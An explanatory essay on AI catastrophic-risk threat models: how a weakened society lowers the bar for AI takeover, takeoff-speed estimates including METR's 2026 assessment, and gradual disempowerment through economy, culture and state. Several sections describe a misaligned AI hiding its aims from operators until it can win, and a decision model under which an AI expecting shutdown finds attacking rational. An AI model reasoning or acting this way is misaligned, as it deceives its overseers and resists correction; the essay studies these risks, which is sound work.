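# Gradual disempowerment, sudden AI takeover and the elimination of a weakened human society

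## What it means for humanity to be weakened, disempowered or eliminated

Researchers who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) often ask how capable an AI system would have to be to end human society. The answer depends partly on how resilient the society is. A country with spare food, working hospitals and engineers who can run its power stations by hand may survive an attack that would destroy a country without them. If the transition to advanced AI weakens these protections or takes them out of human control, an AI well short of overwhelming superintelligence might be able to end human society, and so might an accident. A forecast based only on the growth of AI ability would then predict the danger later than it arrives.

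Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Superintelligence means a system far more capable than people. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence, which may be fast (days to months) or slow (years to decades). *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) describes a fast takeoff as a rupture in history and a slow one as an incremental process that yields fairly stable machines. A slow takeoff gives people more time to notice and correct problems, but it also gives companies and governments more time to hand work over to machines, so it is not obviously safer for a society that might weaken along the way.

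Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend. A misaligned system pursues something else, and can do so without being conscious or malicious. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) uses the same definition. Extinction is the clearest example, but Ord also includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship.

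### Three outcomes

The phrase "eliminate humanity" covers outcomes that differ in who survives and what the survivors can still do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three of these outcomes.

Humanity is permanently disempowered if people are alive, and perhaps comfortable, but have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way of getting it back. For example, a country's citizens might be well fed and still vote while AI systems set the budget, run the banks and command the army, and no minister, judge or voter could overrule them in practice. People often delegate decisions to machines without being disempowered, because they keep the power to change the rules or replace the machine.

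In an irreversible collapse, society's institutions disappear, though some people survive. For example, electricity, long-distance trade and national government might fail across the world, leaving the survivors to farm in scattered settlements. A collapse could last several centuries and still end in recovery. It is irreversible only if the survivors have lost the means to regain enough knowledge, organisation and industry for a viable civilisation, which need not resemble the present one.

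Extinction means that no humans are left, as would happen if an engineered disease reached every community and killed everyone in it. A disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if anyone survived.

An argument for one of these outcomes is not yet an argument for another. People live far apart and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so a process that wrecked every government on Earth would need some further mechanism to kill all the survivors. And a population can lose its influence without any disaster at all. Sienicki and Sienicki express this last point as a sum. Let C stand for a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI brings about, E for any of the three permanent outcomes, and Q for the chance that people avoid all three once C has happened. Then

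P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

The second term covers gradual disempowerment without a catastrophe, which forecasts of disasters alone leave out. A society's strength affects the first term. Suppose, for illustration, that C has a 10 percent chance and that Q, the chance that people would then avoid all three permanent outcomes, is 90 percent. The first term is then 1 percent. If society becomes fragile and Q falls to 45 percent, the first term rises to 5.5 percent, even if AI's capabilities stay the same. Fragility would probably also make C more likely.

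### Strategic advantage and crucial capabilities

The idea that the danger depends on the world's defences as well as on the AI goes back at least to Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), a chapter on the many separate routes by which AI could cause a disaster. Much of the earlier writing had relied on the argument that an AGI could become superintelligent and that a superintelligence could take over the world. In a summary of the chapter, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala points out that an AI with only the abilities needed for a takeover would be just as dangerous as one that surpassed people at everything.

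Sotala calls these abilities crucial capabilities and concentrates on three: social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. How good an AI must be at one of them to be dangerous varies with the circumstances. For example, the offensive biological skill needed to pose a major risk depends on the world's biological defences. A new pathogen is more dangerous to a world whose laboratories have closed than to one that can spot outbreaks within days and make vaccines quickly. In some circumstances human-level ability is enough, since whoever has authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a world war without superhuman intelligence.

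The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as one large enough for complete world domination. Sotala's chapter adds a lower threshold, a major strategic advantage, which is large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. "Catastrophic" here means serious damage on a global scale and ten million or more deaths. (The word has no settled definition. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reserves it for harms that reach about a tenth of the world's population, roughly eighty times as many people, though that figure includes everyone affected and not only deaths.) An AI that destroyed most of humanity and itself in the same attack would have a major strategic advantage without ever achieving world domination. The concept also covers cases where defences might prevent world domination but not a catastrophe.

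When would an AI with such an advantage use it? The chapter, which appeared in Polish as Sotala (2024), *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI*, borrows a simple model from the researcher Carl Shulman. A rational AI that gives an attack the probability P of succeeding will attack if

P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation),

where U is the value that the AI expects from each result. As long as success is worth more to it than failure, solving for P gives the odds it needs:

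P > [U(cooperation) − U(failure)] / [U(success) − U(failure)].

If a successful takeover is worth 100 to the AI, a failed one 0 and continued cooperation 60, attacking is rational only if the chance of success is above 60 percent. That chance is higher against a weak society, so the same AI, with the same goals and abilities, could find it rational to cooperate with a strong society and attack a weak one. The threshold can also change. An AI that expects people to shut it down soon gains little by cooperating, and if cooperation is worth only 20 to it, any chance above 20 percent is enough.

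The kind of weakness also affects the risk of an attack. While an AI depends on human workers for its electricity and spare parts, an attack that ruins the economy also cuts off the AI's supplies. Sotala therefore lists a high level of existing automation among the factors that make an attack more likely. A society whose factories have stopped may be easier to defeat than one with automated mines, factories and power stations, but only the automated society could keep the AI running after an attack.

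Sotala also describes how one failure could make the next more harmful. In a scenario called "The wars of the desperate AIs", several misaligned systems of modest ability each suspect that a stronger rival is about to act. They attack early, despite poor odds, and do catastrophic damage before people contain them. The result is what Bostrom and colleagues call global turbulence, in which institutions are under strain and long-term planning becomes difficult. Another out-of-control project could then do more harm than it would have done in calmer times. Gradual and sudden gains in power can also be combined. In an earlier post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala notes that an AI which had slowly gathered a great deal of power might later find a way to make itself far more powerful suddenly.

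### The weakened-society argument

Other researchers have since developed parts of this picture. Under Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms add up until society collapses. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing influence step by step as AI replaces them. Bales argues that an AI needs less capability to take over a society in crisis. The common argument has four premises.

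1. **Erosion.** The transition to advanced AI reduces society's resilience (its capacity to absorb a shock and recover from it) or the control that people have over it.
2. **Falling threshold.** The less resilience or control people have left, the less ability it takes to finish their society off.
3. **Push.** Some AI or some event supplies that ability.
4. **No recovery.** People cannot undo the result.

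Two curves plotted against time can show how the premises fit together. One is the destructive ability that AI supplies, and the other is the ability needed to end human society. The danger begins when the first curve rises to meet the second, which is flat if society stays as strong as it is now but slopes down if society weakens, so that the two meet sooner. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly describe a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can do to control them, and they warn that neither quantity has an agreed measure. Even a widening gap would not prove much by itself, because existing safeguards may be stronger than they currently need to be.

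*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says AI might also strengthen society by improving the detection of cyberattacks, speeding up the development of medical countermeasures and repairing old, insecure computer code. The claim that AI weakens society is therefore a claim that the harms outweigh such benefits in a transition that goes badly. If people can influence that balance, they can also influence the danger. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) makes this case for resilience, calling it a "foundational, albeit overlooked" way to reduce existential risk and a more tractable one than slowing AI development or solving alignment.

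The erosion premise also covers two different conditions, a society becoming less resilient or its people losing control, and either can happen without the other. A fully automated economy might withstand a pandemic better than today's, since machines don't fall ill, even if the people in it had no say over anything. An AI that already runs the economy may be able to seize power by doing little more than refusing to obey. If people keep control but lose their reserves, the more likely danger is a shock from any source, which need not involve an AI with aims of its own.

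The threshold for defeating humanity doesn't necessarily fall as humanity weakens, because weakness is relative to the attack. Cutting the electricity supply would devastate a modern city but hardly affect a village that has none. Similarly, people who had already lost their infrastructure would be easier to defeat by force but harder to hurt by hacking. Each scenario therefore needs to specify which weakness makes which attack easier.

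The premise that something will eventually topple a weakened society may be the easiest to grant, provided the weakness lasts. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) describes a "state of vulnerability" in which an AI system has, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as a catalyst appears. The catalyst may be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. This vulnerability concerns what AI systems can reach rather than how fragile society is, so it only partly matches the weakened-society argument, but the paper's reasoning about time applies to both. Unless the chance of a catalyst is zero, one becomes likely over a long enough period. For example, a constant and independent risk of 1 percent a year adds up to more than 50 percent after about 70 years. This assumes that nobody repairs the vulnerability in the meantime.

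Which premise matters most depends on the outcome. For permanent disempowerment, it is the erosion of human control. Once people have lost all practical control, they are disempowered without any further shock, but calling this permanent requires showing that they could not regain control. For collapse, the most important premise is the falling threshold, meaning that smaller shocks become enough to cause it. Societies have survived wars, plagues and financial crashes, so anyone making this argument must explain why an AI-dependent society would collapse under a shock that others withstood. Whether the collapse would be permanent depends on whether society could recover.

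Whether a collapse leads to extinction depends almost entirely on whether the survivors can recover. A small push that ended organised society would still leave people alive on islands, in mountains and on remote farms. Humanity would die out only if conditions after the collapse killed all of them or something tracked them down, and finding and killing survivors across the whole planet would take more than a small push.

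### Five questions

Scenarios that lead to these outcomes differ so much in their details that a common set of questions helps in comparing them. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, offers a precedent. Chin's sudden loss of control involves a single, competent AI and a fairly direct chain of causes, while gradual loss of control is unintentional, involves many agents and runs through feedback between them. Chin's seven dimensions do not include how strong society was beforehand or whether people could recover afterwards. The weakened-society argument depends on both, so the questions it needs are these:

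1. *What weakens society?* In some scenarios nothing does, and the AI defeats a society at full strength.
2. *What triggers the end?* The trigger is the event that turns a weakened condition into collapse. It may be an attack, a breakdown or a war, and a slow loss of influence may have no trigger at all.
3. *Does any AI intend it?* If one does, alignment research bears directly on the danger. If none does, every system could be doing what its owner asked and the outcome could still follow.
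4. *How large must the last push be?* A push is small, in the relevant sense, if it would fail against a healthy society and succeeds against a weakened one. An attack that would succeed against either lends the argument no support.
5. *Could people recover?* The answer depends on who is left and what they still know how to do, and on whether anything is working to stop them.

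## Sudden takeover after an intelligence explosion

In a sudden takeover, AI systems quickly seize control of society against human resistance. The best-known version of the scenario doesn't require society to be weak. Factories still run and armies still obey their governments, but people lose because AI has become far more capable than they are. This scenario is the natural baseline for the weakened-society argument, because the more easily an AI could defeat a healthy society, the less it matters whether society weakens first.

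### From automated research to a seizure of control

The scenario begins inside an AI company, where AI systems take over designing and testing better AI systems. Each generation speeds up work on the next, and ability rises steeply in what researchers call an intelligence explosion. Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* (2014) that this could leave one system far ahead of every person and organisation in research, planning and persuasion. If that system is misaligned, and understands that people would correct it or switch it off, it has a reason to hide its aims while they can still stop it. Once it has a decisive strategic advantage, it no longer needs to hide them and takes control. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence developed with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

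A sudden takeover does not require society to be weakened first. The AI takes over deliberately, once it judges that it would win. The shock to society is enormous, and people could recover only by defeating a system that had already defeated them when they were at full strength.

The scenario is sudden largely because the AI hides its aims. In a written exchange from 2021, Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about how much warning people would get. Yudkowsky compares an AI that can hide 95 percent of the meaning of its actions from its operators with one that is certain it can hide everything. The weaker system does nothing suspicious because its operators would catch it, while the stronger one acts. Perhaps only hours separate the two, and the underlying skill may grow smoothly, but the operators see good behaviour followed by a takeover. Behaviour also changes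 abruptly in Shulman's model of when a rational AI attacks, where an AI that needs a 60 percent chance of success cooperates at 59 percent and attacks at 61. All this assumes that operators judge a system only by what it does. If they could also read its plans, they might catch it while it was still waiting.

### Large numbers of human-level systems

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, argues that AI could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky works from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumes that the first human-level system arrives around 2036. The computing power that produced it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population, and each copy might have the skills of a well-paid scientist or engineer.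 The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had, so their numbers might reach the billions. (An earlier arrival would mean a smaller training run and a lower starting figure.)

People could try to switch off the servers, but Karnofsky thinks such a large population of AIs would probably find some way to protect itself, especially if AI systems across the world were cooperating. Another objection is that rival companies and governments would each have their own AI, creating a balance of power. Karnofsky replies that this doesn't help if the AI systems side with one another against people. However, he assumes this coordination for the sake of argument and doesn't try to show that it would happen. His calculation supports the claim that AI could win if it tried, but not that it would try.

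Karnofsky also disagrees with the first premise of the weakened-society argument. He considers civilisation robust because it has come through world wars and huge social changes without seeming to come close to collapse, so he worries more about outright defeat than about unemployment or misinformation. Yet he also expects that by the time of a takeover, companies would have put AI systems throughout the economy, perhaps in charge of robots and weapons. Such a society could be rich and orderly and still have given up much of its control. His scenario is therefore less purely a defeat of a strong society than it first appears, because people would have made the takeover easier by handing over that control.

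### Whether powerful AI means powerless people

An AI with a decisive strategic advantage might leave people alone or grow powerful in ways that also benefit them. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales asks what would have to be true for humanity to lose out when AI gains power, a question most writers on takeover have neglected.

"Power" can mean the capacity to do things (power-to) or the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't (power-over). If one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other loses by definition, but a gain in power-to can benefit others too. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and influential, but the patients also gain, since they can now do things that illness prevented. The usual argument that AI would seek power, because money and technology help with almost any goal, concerns power-to, so inferring human powerlessness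 directly from it confuses the two meanings.

Bales finds two better arguments, that an AI might seek power over people to use their labour and that it might do so to stop them interfering. Both require what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, in which the AI is strong enough to control people but still has something to gain from their work or fear from their resistance. They also work best if the AI would gain more by force than by trade. Countries often trade for what they want from each other because war harms even the winner, and an AI that used force would risk retaliation from people with AI systems of their own.

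Alternatively, an AI might take resources that people need. This doesn't require a Goldilocks zone, because the AI can harm people without having any use for them. The risk depends on how broad its goals are. A system whose goal is to advise on one stock trade in the next minute has little use for the world's resources, but one that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, might have a use for all of them.

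The losses also differ in kind. People might lose the means to live a decent life, which Bales calls incapacitation, or their say over the direction of civilisation, which he calls disenfranchisement. In one of his examples, humanity keeps the Earth while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy. People may flourish, but they have no influence over most of what civilisation becomes. Bales leaves open whether this counts as disempowerment.

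Bales considers the case for human disempowerment relatively strong if, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky assume, AI systems are far more capable than people and have unbounded ambitions. But he finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative, and he leans towards scepticism about takeover. His conditions also suggest that a society's strength can protect it, because an AI has a reason to trade with a society that can retaliate. Weakness would therefore extend the Goldilocks zone downwards, to AI systems that could not have controlled a healthy society. It would make little difference to an AI so capable that no human society could threaten it.

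### What makes a takeoff fast or slow

The speed of an intelligence explosion depends on the balance between two effects. Better AI does more research, which brings the next improvement sooner. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work.

Suppose the first doubling of AI ability takes 12 months and each later one takes 80 percent as long as the one before. The second takes 9.6 months, the third takes about 7.7, and an endless series of doublings would take 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months in total. The first ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, take 54 months, and the next ten take less than six months. If each doubling instead takes 125 percent as long as the last, progress slows. Three doublings are complete within the first four years, and the tenth is complete after about 33 years.

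The accelerating case also shows how one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage over its rivals. A competitor that stays six months behind the leader is about half a doubling behind after the first year and about ten doublings behind near the end of the series.

Which case is more realistic? Eth and Davidson argued in 2025 that AI research could speed itself up through better software alone, without any more computer chips. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, built a model of how far this might go. It starts when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. From then on,

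next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(β − λα).

Davidson and Houlden define the returns to software research as r = λα/β, where λ accounts for the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel, α measures how much research depends on thinking rather than on computing power for experiments, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

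Their estimates of r run from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, which is close to the dividing line of 1. They put the chance that r is above 1 at about 60 percent. If λα is 0.5, for example, an r of 1.2 means that each doubling takes 94 percent as long as the last, and reaching the 80 percent in the invented example would take an r of about 2.8. Davidson and Houlden also assume that r falls as software approaches its limits, so even an explosive takeoff eventually slows down.

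Even with r below 1, progress could be very fast for a while, because full automation would bring a large initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software progress would start at 2 to 32 times its recent pace, with a median of 8. Overall, they give about a 60 percent chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that they would compress more than ten years into less than one. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2, a language model that wrote passable paragraphs, and ChatGPT.

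Davidson and Houlden call this a "back-of-the-envelope calculation", and much of the input is guesswork. The results describe how fast progress could go if nobody paused the work to check its safety or legality. They also assume that extra thinking can partly make up for a fixed supply of computing power for experiments. If it can't, r is lower. Erdil and Barnett (2025) doubt that such an explosion would get past a tenfold improvement in algorithms. At the other extreme, Bostrom considered a transition from human-level AI to superintelligence within days or weeks plausible. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate falls between these views, as does the time society would have to react.

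### Evidence on speed in 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. After about eleven weeks studying internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, METR's staff concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They added that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them, a caveat Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier pace (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

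METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the change. It attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration, with great uncertainty, to the use of AI in research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In their model, Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from computing power. If the computing half kept its old pace while total progress doubled, software progress must have roughly tripled. This rough estimate is already within the range they expected from full automation, although people still direct the research at Anthropic.

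The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work, and the years used for comparison may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could give other developers "a roadmap". In the same statement, McCandlish cited METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

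Measures of individual productivity are a weaker guide to how fast a company is progressing. Anthropic staff who used its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but METR gave these informal polls very little weight. In a July note, METR (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code as before AI. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic formula gives a productivity gain of 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. The estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI mostly speeds up the less important code, and it could fall further if AI simply writes longer programs. Even if researchers were 2.8 times as productive, the company wouldn't progress 2.8 times as fast, because experiments still need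 computing power.

AI progress can speed up without an intelligence explosion. A new technique can also accelerate AI capabilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four measures and attributed it to reasoning models (systems that work through a problem at length before answering). For an explosion, the gains from AI's research must keep outpacing the growing difficulty of that research, and we cannot tell from one doubling of pace whether they will. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the study and was not confident in the result.

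Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for sharply accelerated, AI-driven progress. In a securities filing in early November, the company said it might soon reach that threshold, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*. The warning concerned future models, and the company had not identified any current model as exceeding the threshold.

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI has said that it is making strong progress towards a model that can do AI research by March 2028, but a company's account of its own plans is weaker evidence than an outside measurement.

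The pace surprised some forecasters. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz thinks AI that can design its own successors without human help may now be less than a year away, and expects that such a fast transition would probably kill everyone. But this timeline comes from a "naive extrapolation", in the post's words, and Mowshowitz allows that the estimates could be wrong, bottlenecks could appear or the companies could stop.

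### How much time society has to weaken

If AI went from human level to superintelligence in three months, few hospitals would have time to replace their staff, and no generation would grow up without learning to do the work. Engineers who could run a power station by hand at the start could still do it at the end. Society would be about as strong as it is now when it faced the AI, and improvements in resilience would help only if people had made them beforehand.

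A takeoff of a few weeks rules out most of the weakening of human society that a slow takeoff makes possible. Over ten or twenty years, companies could replace most of their workers, experienced staff could retire without successors, and governments could come to rely on advice that no official could check, though none of this is inevitable.

A takeoff of a few years could combine gradual disempowerment with a sudden takeover. In the invented example, society has 54 months to adapt its economy to AI during the first ten doublings, and less than six months to deal with the next ten. In the early period, companies might dismiss staff and connect AI to their most important systems because the AI of the time seemed safe enough. A far more capable successor would inherit that access. People might also fail to notice when the early period had ended. UA.News reports that Anthropic admitted it had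 not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and might fail to do so again. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the company's public risk report in August understated the acceleration then under way.

How much society weakens during those early years depends on how widely people use AI before it becomes superintelligent, a central point on which Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed. Christiano expects slightly weaker systems to come first and to change the world themselves. He counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles within some four-year period, growing about 19 percent a year, before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky expects regulation and reluctance to keep weaker systems out of much of the economy, so that output grows about 5 percent a year until the world ends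 abruptly. He also points out that small technical differences can have enormous effects. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain but far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the planet. Christiano replies that engineers are trying to make AI useful, whereas evolution was not selecting apes for usefulness, so AI's usefulness should grow more smoothly.

If Christiano is right, people would probably hand over a great deal of work to AI before any takeover, and the change would be visible in economic statistics. On Yudkowsky's view, a takeover could happen while those statistics still looked ordinary, and society would have had little time to weaken beforehand.

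## Gradual disempowerment through economy, culture and state

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of civilisation even if no AI system seizes power, because companies and governments might hand most of their work to AI. Each step would make sense to whoever took it. A company might replace its accountants because software is cheaper, and a minister might ask an AI system to draft a bill because the draft is better. Enough of these steps, they argue, could leave people permanently without influence and perhaps without the means to live. They presented a version of the paper at a machine-learning conference later that year under the title *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

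### Why institutions serve people

The argument starts from two reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without people. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and publishers need writers and audiences. A government that orders its army to fire on a crowd depends on soldiers who may refuse, and one that ruins its workers loses their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues regard this dependence as a second, implicit form of control, which is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

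If AI can do the work, institutions no longer depend on people to do it. Deliberate control weakens too, since a strike has little force when nobody needs the strikers' work. AI might also follow bad incentives more effectively than people do. For example, some employees of a lender that profits from confusing its customers may be reluctant to mislead anyone, but an AI system trained to maximise the lender's profit might not be.

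David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, applied this reasoning to democracy in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin on the *80,000 Hours* podcast. He said that "life can only get so bad when you're needed," and that liberal democracy spread through competition because states whose citizens had schooling and a say in government could fight better and produce more.

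History supports a weaker version of the claim. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a review that largely agrees with the paper, Mowshowitz points out that many dictatorships have treated their people terribly while still needing them to work and fight. Being needed seems to limit how badly a state treats its people, but it doesn't guarantee that the state treats them well. Rentier states, which live on oil or other natural resources and so depend less on taxing their citizens, give some idea of what happens when the need weakens. Many are autocratic, but Norway grew rich from oil and remained a democracy. Strong institutions can therefore survive at least a partial loss of the state's dependence on its citizens, though no state has yet done without their labour altogether.

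### How people lose influence in each system

The most obvious economic loss is wages. Once AI does a job better and more cheaply, an employer has little reason to pay a person to do it. People may also lose influence over what the economy produces. Companies make what buyers will pay for, so if AI systems and the companies they run do most of the buying, production shifts towards chips, power stations and whatever else they need.

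Duvenaud expects this to look like prosperity at first, perhaps for a long time. Most goods and services become cheaper, and people who no longer work may live in luxury. The danger comes later, when the machine economy has doubled so many times that some basic resource, such as land or energy, becomes scarce again. Suppose a household's income grows by 3 percent a year, but the price of land grows by 6 percent because AI companies keep finding more profitable uses for it. After 24 years, the household earns twice as much but can afford only half as much land. Duvenaud imagines a small group of people living contentedly on an acre of their own, while the government or others in the economy come to see this as decadent, because the same resources could support perhaps millions of digital minds.

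Culture, in this argument, includes the beliefs, stories and customs that people pass on. Until now, every society has depended on human work, so beliefs that made their followers unproductive, or killed them, tended to die out. If AI does the work, beliefs that harm people could spread without making the societies that hold them poorer or weaker. Tom Davidson (2025) disputes much of the paper in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* but calls this a great point. Duvenaud adds that machines will increasingly exchange ideas with one another, so culture could drift in ways that are bad for people.

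A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies loses little revenue if its citizens stop working, and one with automated police and weapons depends less on their loyalty. Kulveit and colleagues also expect politicians to consult AI about which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Elected officials would remain formally in charge, but others might come to see human decisions as slow and as a security risk.

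Duvenaud thinks politicians who rely on AI will probably represent voters better in the short run. But voters will also want to keep their jobs. Every party may promise to protect those jobs, but none will have a workable way to slow automation while competing with other countries. As people lose work, governments could find protest harder to tolerate. Most people now cannot block roads all day because they have jobs and other responsibilities. If 30 or 40 percent of the population had unlimited free time, Duvenaud expects that a state allowing protest as freely as today would collapse, so governments would restrict it. They would also have less reason to let people move freely once nobody had to get to work. And if everyone lived on payments from a fixed public budget, one group's gain would be another's loss, so people would have a reason to want their neighbours to have less political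 influence. Duvenaud concedes that this last argument is weaker if people can campaign together for a larger budget.

Losses of human influence over the economy, culture and the state reinforce each other. Suppose a government tries to protect jobs by law. The companies that profit from automation can spend their growing income on lobbying against the law. Their taxes fund more of the budget each year, so ministers are reluctant to offend them, and voters get much of their news from AI systems that the same companies run. Politics or culture might have corrected a change in the economy alone, but here the economic change weakens both. The influence of each system on the others can also protect people. The three systems currently serve people fairly well, and voters with money and reliable information could use each one to correct the others. The argument therefore holds only if the pressure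 to automate is stronger than these protections.

Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone intending it. Mowshowitz points out that it could happen even if AI systems understood and obeyed every instruction and never rebelled or conspired. The economist Tyler Cowen objected to the paper that AIs in China and America are unlikely to collude against people, but Kulveit and colleagues do not assume collusion. People lose a little more influence each year until they can no longer get it back, and no single event triggers or completes the loss.

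### How competition can remove human approval

An invented example shows how this could happen through ordinary growth. Two firms start at the same size. The first lets its AI make every decision and grows by 10 percent a year. The second requires a person to approve important decisions, which slows its growth to 5 percent. After t years, the second firm's share of their joint size is

1.05^t / (1.05^t + 1.10^t),

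which is 28 percent after 20 years and 9 percent after 50. The second firm has not failed. After 50 years it is more than 11 times its original size, and its managers may well be pleased with their policy. But the part of the two businesses that people supervise has shrunk from half to less than a tenth, although nobody ever took away anyone's authority.

Regulation can stop this if it reaches both firms. If a law requires human approval everywhere, both grow by 5 percent a year and their shares stay equal. But if one country passes the law and an equally large country does not, then by the same arithmetic the regulated country has 9 percent of their joint economy after 50 years. A tax could also equalise the firms' growth. If the government took half of the first firm's growth each year and gave it to citizens, both firms would grow by 5 percent, at least until the first firm moved abroad.

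If people own the shares in both firms, their combined holdings grow about 64-fold in 50 years, compared with 11-fold if both firms had required human approval. People still own both firms, but they supervise less and less of what the firms do. Share ownership therefore protects their income, but they keep control only if they can still make the firms change course.

The example also assumes that human control slows the second firm's growth every year. Suppose instead that the firm spends one year making its AI trustworthy, without growing, and then grows at 10 percent a year like its rival. It keeps 48 percent of their joint size indefinitely, whereas even a slightly lower growth rate, if permanent, would eventually shrink its share to almost nothing. Much of the disagreement over gradual disempowerment comes down to whether human control would slow growth permanently or only delay it once.

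### Who would own the AI, and whom it would serve

Davidson accepts that people will stop earning wages but doubts that they will lose their economic power. If AI systems earn no wages either, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human and can have AI invest for them. If AI systems do earn wages, companies can quickly make more systems, and competition may drive wages down to the cost of running them, leaving the systems nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50 percent. Davidson also expects people with money to keep their cultural influence, because they decide what to pay for. Some will choose entertainment that harms them, but others will see them do worse and copy the people who chose well.

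Kulveit replied in the comments on Davidson's post that these protections all rely heavily on the state, which has to enforce property rights and collect the taxes. Davidson answered that incomes already depend on the state. But workers who lose their savings can still earn a living, so a failure of the state would hurt them less than people whose only income is dividends.

Another commenter, replying on Kulveit's behalf, pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. This is good evidence that many people could miss out on the wealth from AI, but weaker evidence that everyone would be disempowered, because those companies still had human owners.

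Owners can also lose control of what they own. Kulveit noted that Britain collects its taxes in the king's name, though the king has almost no say in how the government spends them. Duvenaud's example is the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth it created. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's post about the paper, uses the same history to suggest that gradual and peaceful disempowerment could be good, since few people now regret the aristocracy's decline. The comparison works less well for humanity as a whole, because the aristocrats lost their influence to other people.

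A commenter on Davidson's post objected to the royal example, arguing that British kings did not lose their power quietly and gradually. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I and overthrew James II, the French executed Louis XVI, and later monarchs gave up their remaining power partly because they knew what had happened to these kings. On this reading, the history of monarchy more closely resembles a violent AI takeover in some countries, followed by peaceful surrender in the rest.

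The same commenter thinks persuasion played some part, because kings and aristocrats read writers such as Voltaire who argued against their privileges. They put up with this because few defenders of aristocracy were as witty. AI could make good writing so easy to produce that such a shortage would no longer matter. Even if groups favouring AI rule funded 99 percent of the AI systems that produce culture, the other 1 percent might be almost as engaging, and people might prefer it. Kulveit is less confident that people's preferences would protect them, because culture shapes those preferences. He says anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times as rich as the people behind them. Davidson replied that people would own the AI systems that produce culture, which would give them some control over it.

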